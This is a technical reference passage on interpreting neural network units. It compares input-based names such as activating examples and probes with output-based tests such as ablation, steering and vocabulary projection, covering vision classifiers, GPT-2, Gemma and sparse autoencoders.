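If a unit in a scene classifier detects beds, and the classifier uses it to recognise bedrooms, then switching the unit off should make the classifier worse at recognising bedrooms but not waterfalls. Researchers can check this by changing the unit's activation and running the rest of the network. Because the unit was named from the inputs that activate it, the test links two ways of interpreting a representation, by its inputs and by its effect on the output.

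### Information that a model carries but does not use

Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property such as tense from a model's representation, and then look for the dimensions that help the probe most. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) argues that the model itself may not use those dimensions for that property.

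They compared three rankings of the 768 dimensions of M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. Two came from probes. The third, Probeless, ranks dimensions by how much their average activation differs between, for example, past-tense and present-tense words. To see which dimensions the model uses, they shifted the top-ranked ones from one value of the property towards another:

new h_k = h_k + α_k × (average for past tense − average for present tense)

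The later layers then produced a word from the altered representation. The change counted as a success if "makes" became "made", but not if it became "prepared".

The Gaussian probe picked the best small sets of dimensions for predicting a property, but another ranking method, Probeless, picked better dimensions for changing the model's output. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 80 of Gaussian's dimensions in layer 2 changed the gender and nothing else in 25% of cases, while shifting 50 of Probeless's dimensions did so in 37%. The dimensions that best predict gender are therefore not the ones the model relies on most.

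The shifts were large. The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked dimension, so if its averages differed by 0.2, it would move by 1.6, probably far outside its usual range. The experiment shows that changing these dimensions affects later layers, but not that the dimensions' ordinary variation determines a word's gender.

### What ablation can miss

A simpler test is ablation, which fixes a dimension at zero or at its average. Antverg and Belinkov could usually set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero without increasing the model's errors. When they zeroed the 50 Probeless dimensions for Spanish gender, the gender never changed and only 1% of words came out wrong, compared with 49% after the shift. Dimensions can therefore affect the output even if ablating them has little effect.

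Removing a unit can leave the output unchanged because another unit detects the same thing. Suppose two units, a and b, both detect feathers, and the next layer computes the smaller of 1 and a + b. If both activations are 1, the result is 1. Removing either unit leaves it at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

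Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by creating activations that never occur naturally. For example, if a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, fixing it at its average sets it to 1, a value it never takes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than fixing them at zero. Similarly, if two units are always active together, removing one gives the later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may have little to do with the unit's normal role.

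Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that ablation tests a network that learned its task with the unit present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

### Are selective units important?

Units that respond mainly to one category are the easiest to name. Morcos and colleagues tested whether they also matter more to the network. They defined a unit's selectivity as

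(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues removed each unit in turn and measured how much the network's loss increased over the whole test set. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Removing selective units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was also no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

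They had measured selectivity for classes, however, and noted that the result might not extend to features. For example, a bed detector in a scene classifier could be active for bedrooms, hostels and hotel rooms, so its selectivity for any one class could be modest even if "bed" were a perfect name for it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to particular classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A drop of 23 percentage points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points.

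The bed unit was one of many whose removal hurt a particular class. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. With 365 classes, one could show a large drop by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. This reduced accuracy on individual classes less than removing units did.

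Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the class that was most affected. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together, but not when they removed units one at a time. Backup units could explain the difference if they compensate for the loss of a single unit. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

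Zhou and colleagues also came close to testing names directly. They trained a classifier to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed, using the unit's overlap with each of about 1,200 labelled concepts. On two networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time, choosing among 365 classes. The concepts a unit detects therefore help predict the effect of removing it. But the classifier used the unit's overlap with every concept, which is much more information than a single name, and it was still wrong for most units.

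How much a single unit matters depends on how the network was trained. In a network trained with half of the layer's channels switched off at random on each step, removing a single unit hurt performance on any class much less, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a concept.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training to get around the limits of ablation. Networks needed little selectivity, and some performed better with less. A network can therefore recognise bedrooms without a unit devoted to them. But if a network does have such a unit, Zhou and colleagues' results still describe what the unit does in that network.

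### Removing the units behind a scene class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the method of *Network Dissection* to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. They then removed each unit separately and ranked the units by how much the removal reduced accuracy for one class. For ski resorts, the four most important units were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

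They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups of them on other images:

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

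Recognizing ski resorts therefore depends on a small set of units that matter little for the other classes. The pattern held for all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. Units important for many classes also matched their labelled concepts more closely than units important for one class or none.

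The labels make sense for a ski resort, but Bau and colleagues looked at them after they had found the units. They did not ask people to predict from the labels which class would lose accuracy. The drop in accuracy also cannot confirm a label's exact wording. If the "snow" unit actually responded to any large white area, removing it would reduce accuracy on ski resorts just as much.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose units by name and then changed them. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image-generating network, that had been trained on pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

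This is better evidence for the names, because "tree" and "door" predicted what would change before anyone changed it. But the names don't fully explain the output. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help draw trees, and the name "door" doesn't indicate that the effect depends on location.

Leavitt and Morcos praise the GAN work for testing causes, and describe a stronger test of single units. Removing a unit that detects curves should hurt recognition of round objects in proportion to how selective the unit is for curves. Researchers should compare that damage with the damage from removing the best combination of units for detecting curves. If removing the combination does more damage, the network relies more on the combination than on the single unit. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions doesn't show which the network relies on more, since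 a random direction is unlikely to detect curves.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known named unit in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier to its 4,096 units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with an absolute-value penalty like the one in Wong and colleagues' sparse layers. One unit contributed noticeably more to the classifier than the others.

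A cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed its value while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were positive when the unit was set to 1 and negative when it was set to −1, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

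Donnelly and Roegiest removed the same unit in 2019. Leavitt and Morcos report that this had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect and label sentiment.

These results are compatible, because an accuracy of 92.30% shows that the unit is enough to classify most reviews, but not that the other 4,095 units are insufficient. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern in their dense sentiment classifier, which hardly needed its five largest weights. "Sentiment" is a good name for what the unit carries and correctly predicts what happens when someone fixes the unit at an extreme value, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model depends on this unit to recognise sentiment. The classifier's weights could not have shown this, because Radford and colleagues fitted them to sentiment labels, not to the model's predictions of the next character.

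### Testing descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, they treated each of 300 high-scoring descriptions as a claim that the neuron is active on every phrase that fits the description and on no others. They had GPT-3.5 list phrases that fit, and they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron.

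On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated it fit the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week, for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure of accuracy (F1), so they did not help identify such errors.

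The output test copies a neuron's activation from one prompt into another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with the next year. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The researchers replace "2023" with another word, such as "college", run the model, and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the original prompt with the neuron fixed at that value. If the neuron passes on the information that the word is a year, the model should behave as it did with "college" and stop giving the next year.

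Swapping activations has an advantage over ablation because the inserted value is one the neuron takes on a real input. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied, and even the highest-scoring descriptions had "little to no causal efficacy".

This test is demanding because many neurons in GPT-2 XL may respond to years, so swapping one could leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses it. If the test considers only the most likely next word, as in the researchers' example, it also misses changes in the probabilities that are too small to alter that word. The failure is clear evidence against using such descriptions to decide which neuron to edit, but weaker evidence that the neurons do nothing related to their descriptions.

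### Measuring units by their effects

Instead of naming units from their activations and then testing them, researchers can measure the effects from the start. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, do this with a method called CODEC. A hidden unit has no fixed output weight, so CODEC uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output y changes with the unit's activation h_j. It moves from a baseline input to the actual image in ten steps and adds up

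contribution of unit j = Σ (gradient of y with respect to h_j) × (change in h_j)

These contributions add up to approximately the total change in the output. In the earlier example with two feather units, the output rises until both activations reach 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each unit therefore gets a contribution of 0.5, whereas removing either one alone would suggest it contributes nothing.

For 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Melander and colleagues computed how much each channel in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels are equally active and 1 if only one is active. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined, and became sparser towards the output. Many channels therefore respond to a photograph but have little influence on how the network classifies it. A strongly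 active channel can also have a negative contribution, which can't be seen from its activation because a ReLU's output is never negative.

Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions to find *modes*, groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and another on the activations for comparison. For each ImageNet class, they took the mode that correlated best with it and either removed its main channels or kept only those. In one layer, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes for black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across classes, modes based on contributions gave this kind of control with fewer channels than modes based on activations.

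The comparison is somewhat biased toward contributions. CODEC doesn't use class labels, but it measures contributions to the class the network predicts, so its modes include information about the prediction. That would help them match classes even if activations described the hidden layers equally well. The removal experiments are more convincing than the correlations because they test what the channels do.

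Control was weaker in a vision transformer. Removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information past the removed layer. In the deeper half of the network, Melander and colleagues removed the residual-stream dimensions that were most prominent in a class's activation mode, and this hurt other classes more than the class itself. They suggest that these dimensions represent the class but count against it, so a name based on their activations would predict the opposite of their effect.

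CODEC does not produce names. The researchers interpreted some modes by highlighting the parts of a photograph that contributed through them. For two modes related to violins, these parts were shiny wood and hands. The researchers did not test whether these descriptions predict the effect of removing the modes.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* gives a more general argument against relying on activations. For a ReLU network to treat two kinds of input differently, their activations must be separable by a flat boundary in some layer. But separability doesn't guarantee that the network treats them differently, because the next layer could have weights of zero on the direction that separates them, which no analysis of the activations alone could detect.

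The researchers illustrated the problem with small pictures of clothes, whose colour was sometimes related to the type of garment and sometimes random. A probe could read the colour from a classifier's activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task. The researchers then replaced the activations with *centroids*. An input's centroid records how much a small change in each dimension would change the outputs of the later layers, summed over those outputs. A probe could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant to the task.

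However, a sum over the outputs can hide a dimension's effects. If a dimension raises the logit for "shirt" by 1 and lowers the logit for "coat" by 1, its total effect is 0, even though it could change which of the two the network predicts.

The researchers also used centroids to look for a neuron in GPT-2 Large that Clement and Joseph had found by altering neurons one at a time. On a prompt about climbing an apple tree and picking its fruit, this neuron promotes the word "an". When altered, it changed the centroid more than about 99.8% of the other neurons in its layer did. Its usual name, the "an" neuron, describes the word it promotes rather than the inputs that activate it.

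## In language models, do inputs or vocabulary weights describe a unit better?

Most names in the previous sections describe the inputs that activate a unit. Others, like that of the "an" neuron, describe what a unit promotes. Researchers can look for names of this second kind without running any text through the model. A language model's output layer has a weight vector for every token in the vocabulary, and comparing a unit with these vectors shows which tokens it promotes and suppresses.

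### Reading tokens off the weights

An active neuron adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The vector of a sparse autoencoder feature plays the same role. *Vocabulary projection* turns this *write vector* into one number per token:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When the unit's activation is positive, the unit promotes the tokens with the highest values in w and suppresses those with the lowest.

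Suppose a unit's vector v is (3, 0, −3), which LayerNorm changes to (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, −1) for "war", (1, 1, 1) for "tax" and (−1, 1, 0) for "peace", the dot products are 2.45 for "war", 0 for "tax" and −1.22 for "peace", so the unit promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". Doubling v would give the same values, so the projection shows which tokens a unit promotes but not how strongly it affects the output.

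The method grew out of two earlier ideas. The *logit lens*, introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. In GPT-2, this produced rough predictions of the next token, which later layers refined. For example, the top prediction after "We train GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor" at one layer and became "oregressive" at later layers.

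The other idea comes from Mor Geva and colleagues, who described MLP neurons as *key-value memories* in 2021. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches certain inputs, and its write vector is the value, which the neuron adds when the key matches. In 2022 they proposed that these values promote concepts in the vocabulary. So a name based on inputs describes the key, and one based on vocabulary projection describes the value. The two can be very different. A blog post by Geva and others, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives the example of a feature that activates on dangerous requests and promotes refusal.

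### Why early layers are harder to read

For a neuron before the last layer, the projection shows only the direct effect on the logits. If the neuron writes "Ireland" and this causes a later layer to add "Dublin", the projection will list only "Ireland".

The projection also depends on early layers using the same directions as the unembedding matrix. If a model stored information in rotated axes and rotated it back before the end, projections from the rotated layers would be meaningless. Models have some tendency to keep the same axes, because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but they don't always. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of a GPT-Neo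 model with 2.7 billion parameters, but a *tuned lens*, which learns a correction for each layer, gave interpretable predictions before that layer.

Even a readable list can be misleading, because it may show what a feature detects when the method is supposed to show what it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found coherent lists for many sparse autoencoder features as early as layers 0 and 1 of Gemma 2, but these lists matched the tokens that activated the features. One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary", and its list consists of forms of that word. Raising its activation moderately had no visible effect on the model's writing, but raising it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

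### Comparing the two kinds of description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a unit. In each, a language model writes the description, but from different evidence:

- *MaxAct* uses the text that activates the unit most, as in Bills and colleagues' pipeline.
- *VocabProj* uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the unit's vocabulary projection.
- *TokenChange* fixes the unit at a high activation while the model reads 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each. It uses the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

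Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange runs the rest of the model, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. The researchers also combined the three methods, by giving the language model all the evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions.

They sampled 4,160 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 Small, along with 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested each description in two ways.

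In the *input test*, a language model uses a unit's description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average than the other five.

In the *steering test*, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers hold the unit at an unusual activation. Three prompts and four activation levels give 12 texts. The researchers repeat this with two random units, then ask GPT-4o mini which of the three sets fits the first unit's description. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

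The "war" unit from the start of this reference shows why a description might pass only one test. Sentences about business competition activate the unit, so "business competition" should pass the input test. But steering the unit makes the model write about war, so a judge looking for texts about business competition could easily choose the wrong ones. "War" should pass the steering test but might fail the input test, because sentences about battles might not activate the unit. A description such as "promotes the concept of war in business contexts" could pass both.

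These are the percentages of descriptions that passed the input test:

| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence | Joined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual stream features | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 2, MLP features | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1, residual stream features | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP features | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
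| GPT-2 Small, residual stream features | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP features | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 |

And these are the percentages that passed the steering test:

| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence | Joined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual stream features | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
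| Gemma 2, MLP features | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1, residual stream features | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP features | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream features | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP features | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

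Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that MaxAct is better on the input test and the output-based methods are better on the steering test. MaxAct is clearly better on the input test, where it beats both other methods in every row. The evidence for the steering claim is weaker. VocabProj beats MaxAct in only four of seven rows, and its lead is larger than the uncertainty in only two, Gemma 2's residual stream features and Llama's neurons. It does clearly worse than MaxAct on Llama's residual stream features. TokenChange scores higher than MaxAct in six rows, but never by more than seven points.

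The neurons in the last row are the simplest case here because each is a single dimension. Their high scores on the input test are partly an artefact. A neuron's activation differs at least slightly between almost any two sentences, so a useless description would pass about half the time. A sparse autoencoder feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, and its description then fails.

On the steering test, MaxAct's descriptions of neurons score 36.9%, barely above guessing. If each description either identifies the right texts or leaves the judge to guess, about 5% of them help, compared with 19% for VocabProj. A refined version of MaxAct, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activation, raised the input score to 89.8% but the steering score only to 39%, so better descriptions of a neuron's inputs hardly helped to predict its effects.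 Huang and colleagues likewise found little causal effect behind descriptions of GPT-2's neurons.

Combining the methods usually improved both scores, but the gains did not always come from covering both inputs and outputs. On the steering test for Gemma 2's residual stream features, evidence from VocabProj and TokenChange together scored 63.0%, and adding MaxAct's evidence raised this only to 64.9%. A joined description is also longer, which gives the judge more chances to find a match. Joining three descriptions, each based on a different set of activating sentences, would show how much length matters.

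The researchers estimate that both output-based methods need at least 100 times less computation than MaxAct, even when MaxAct processes only 3.2 million tokens. This is plausible for VocabProj, which needs only a matrix multiplication. But MaxAct processes its tokens once for all units, whereas TokenChange processes about 1,000 tokens for each unit. TokenChange therefore processes as many tokens as MaxAct after describing 3,100 units, and the smallest autoencoders in the study have 16,000 features.

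### How often do the descriptions agree?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand:

| Relation | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | both describe the same concept |
| Composition | 23% | they describe different aspects that make sense together |
| Abstraction | 23% | the output description is more general |
| Different | 13% | they have no clear connection |

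One feature in the composition group responds most strongly to words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral", and promotes "day", "week" and "year". Its MaxAct description is about political events, and its VocabProj description is about measuring time. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day".

The comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests, so the shares may not apply to features in general. Many features fail at least one test, and their descriptions may well disagree more often.

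Output-based descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which never activate on the collected text. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders are dead, so MaxAct can't describe them. For each of 1,850 dead features, the researchers used the tokens and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange to write up to 1,600 prompts. 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features activated on at least one of their prompts. In most of these cases, the successful prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. Some prompts might work by luck with so many attempts, so prompts made from random tokens would be a useful comparison. A feature that responds to a single isolated word may also have no role in ordinary text.

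### Does the steering test favour output-based descriptions?

TokenChange describes a unit by fixing it at a high activation and recording which tokens become more likely. The steering test also fixes the unit at a high activation, then checks which words appear. The judge is instructed to look for literal words from the description. A high score therefore shows that the description predicts the effect of steering, but not that it describes what the unit does at normal activations.

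The test might also favour VocabProj because of how the researchers set the activations. They chose levels that changed the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts, using one positive and one negative activation for each amount. Sparse autoencoder features like those in this study cannot have negative activations, so half of the texts reflect activations that never normally occur. VocabProj's evidence includes the tokens that a negative activation would promote, while MaxAct's includes only inputs that make the activation high.

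In a trial on 800 features, stronger steering produced similar scores but more garbled text. The results therefore don't depend much on the exact strength, although the trial didn't test naturally occurring activations.

In a separate study, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features. They preferred MaxAct for describing inputs, VocabProj for outputs, and the combination of all three methods for both. This makes it less likely that the main result comes only from the automated judge. VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than the researchers expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many texts.

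### Effects that no list of tokens can show

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that vocabulary-based methods may work poorly for features that are hard to describe in words, such as those that track a token's position in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in the first few layers whose activation depends on this position. A list of the tokens these neurons promote probably wouldn't reveal this, but a graph of activation against position would.

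The same study found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with almost no direct effect on any logit, even though its weights are among the largest in the model. Its write vector is nearly at right angles to the unembedding vectors. Adding this vector makes the residual stream longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else. This moves the logits closer together, which makes the model less certain without changing the order of its predictions much.

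Suppose the only two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, so the first has a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles the length of the residual stream, the logits shrink to 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73%. The researchers confirmed this kind of effect by fixing the neuron at different activations. They call such a neuron an *entropy neuron*, after the standard measure of uncertainty. Vocabulary projection would still rank every token for this neuron, so an automated method could name it with high confidence based on differences that hardly affect the output.

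### Features that detect and features that promote

Descriptions based on inputs and outputs may differ because many units are mainly useful for one or the other. Arad and colleagues tested this by giving each sparse autoencoder feature two scores, both based on the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection:

- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on the list.
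- The *output score* measures how much a token on the list gains when the researchers strongly activate the feature after the prompt "In my experience,". It is roughly the probability of the list's best-ranked token.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

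The researchers scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features had high scores on both.

A low input score means only that a feature's inputs don't match its projection. The feature that responds to "election" and promotes "year" would have an input score near zero, even though its inputs are easy to describe.

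A few features scored high on both, but they were often poor at steering the model towards their apparent concept. One has "contact" at the top of its list, and activating it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. It seems to promote words that usually follow "contact", much as the "primary" feature promotes "school".

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. AxBench, an existing benchmark, pairs each feature with a concept and scores the steered text on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

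| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, originally published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports an improvement of two to three times over the published result. Compared with the researchers' own repetition of that result, selecting features by their measured effect improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. A feature's measured effect is therefore a useful guide to whether steering will work, but even the selected features did only about half as well as asking the model for the concept.

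Standard naming methods can also misdescribe features that mainly promote tokens. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the descriptions of 50 Gemma 2 features that Delphi, a widely used automated tool, had written from activating text. For seven of the features, they judged that Delphi had described the inputs when the feature's effect on the next token explained it better.

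The usual scoring makes this hard to correct. A person described one of the seven as anticipating a next token related to applications. A language model using this description to predict which sentences activate the feature scored 55%, compared with 85.5% using Delphi's description of the inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that could steer the model to discover such features, but the agent rarely steered because doing so didn't improve its scores.

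### Classifying neurons by their weights

Researchers can also ask how many neurons have output weights that are easy to interpret. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* defines three types by how a neuron's effects are distributed across the vocabulary:

- A *prediction neuron* strongly promotes a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and hardly affects the rest.
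- A *suppression neuron* does the opposite, for example by lowering the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- A *partition neuron* divides the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the others.

In five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starts, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. Five models from a separate family, Pythia, showed a similar pattern.

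Suppression neurons show how badly an input-based name can mislead. Those that suppress years make the model less likely to predict a year, but they are active far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who looked only at when they are active would reasonably conclude that they help the model predict years. The researchers suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from being overconfident.

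However, only 1–5% of neurons are clear enough to classify this way, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025).

Their own method compares what a neuron reads with what it writes, and applies to every neuron in the 12 newer models they studied. These models use *gated* neurons, which have two sets of input weights. If x is the normalised residual stream, a neuron's activation is

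Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If both dot products are positive, the activation is positive and the neuron adds its write vector. If only the second is negative, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts that vector, suppressing the tokens it would otherwise promote. A vocabulary projection therefore shows which tokens a gated neuron affects, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them on a particular input.

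One neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, promotes the token "when" if the residual stream points towards other words about time but not already towards "when". If the stream points towards neither, the neuron suppresses "when" further. The name "when" would fit the neuron's projection but leave out this suppression.

Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's write vector and its two sets of input weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of neurons had a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 with at least one set, meaning they write in roughly the direction they read or its opposite. The share reached 50% in layers 7 to 11, where most of these neurons strengthened what they detected. In the last few layers of all 12 models, neurons tended more towards weakening what they detected.

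For the other 75%, the reading and writing directions are less closely related, but the input and output descriptions may still match, because directions are only a rough guide to meaning. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose two sets of input weights are nearly at right angles and still seem to detect the same concept. They examined only a few neurons by hand, mostly from the last layers, and chose ones they expected to be easy to interpret.

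*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prediction and suppression neurons in models that run the same block of layers several times before producing an output. In most of these models, the neurons are concentrated in the final layers, which run only once. One model, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block. A neuron there has the same vocabulary projection, and so the same list of promoted tokens, on every pass. But what it writes on early passes goes through more layers before the output, so its effect on the output could change from one pass to the next.

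## Should one name neurons or learned sparse features?

Researchers who want to name the parts of a language model can use the neurons it already has, or train a second model to find directions that might be easier to name. From about 2023, most chose these *learned features*, because many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 found that neurons work better for this than researchers had thought, especially in later layers.

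### Why researchers turned to learned features

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the early evidence against naming neurons as concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started labelled GPT-2's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

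If superposition causes this, the concepts are still in the representation, but as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover them. Its encoder turns a representation x into feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds x from those activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The b terms are constants. Each row of W_enc is the direction that one feature reads, and each column of W_dec is the direction that it writes. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

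‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations for each token.

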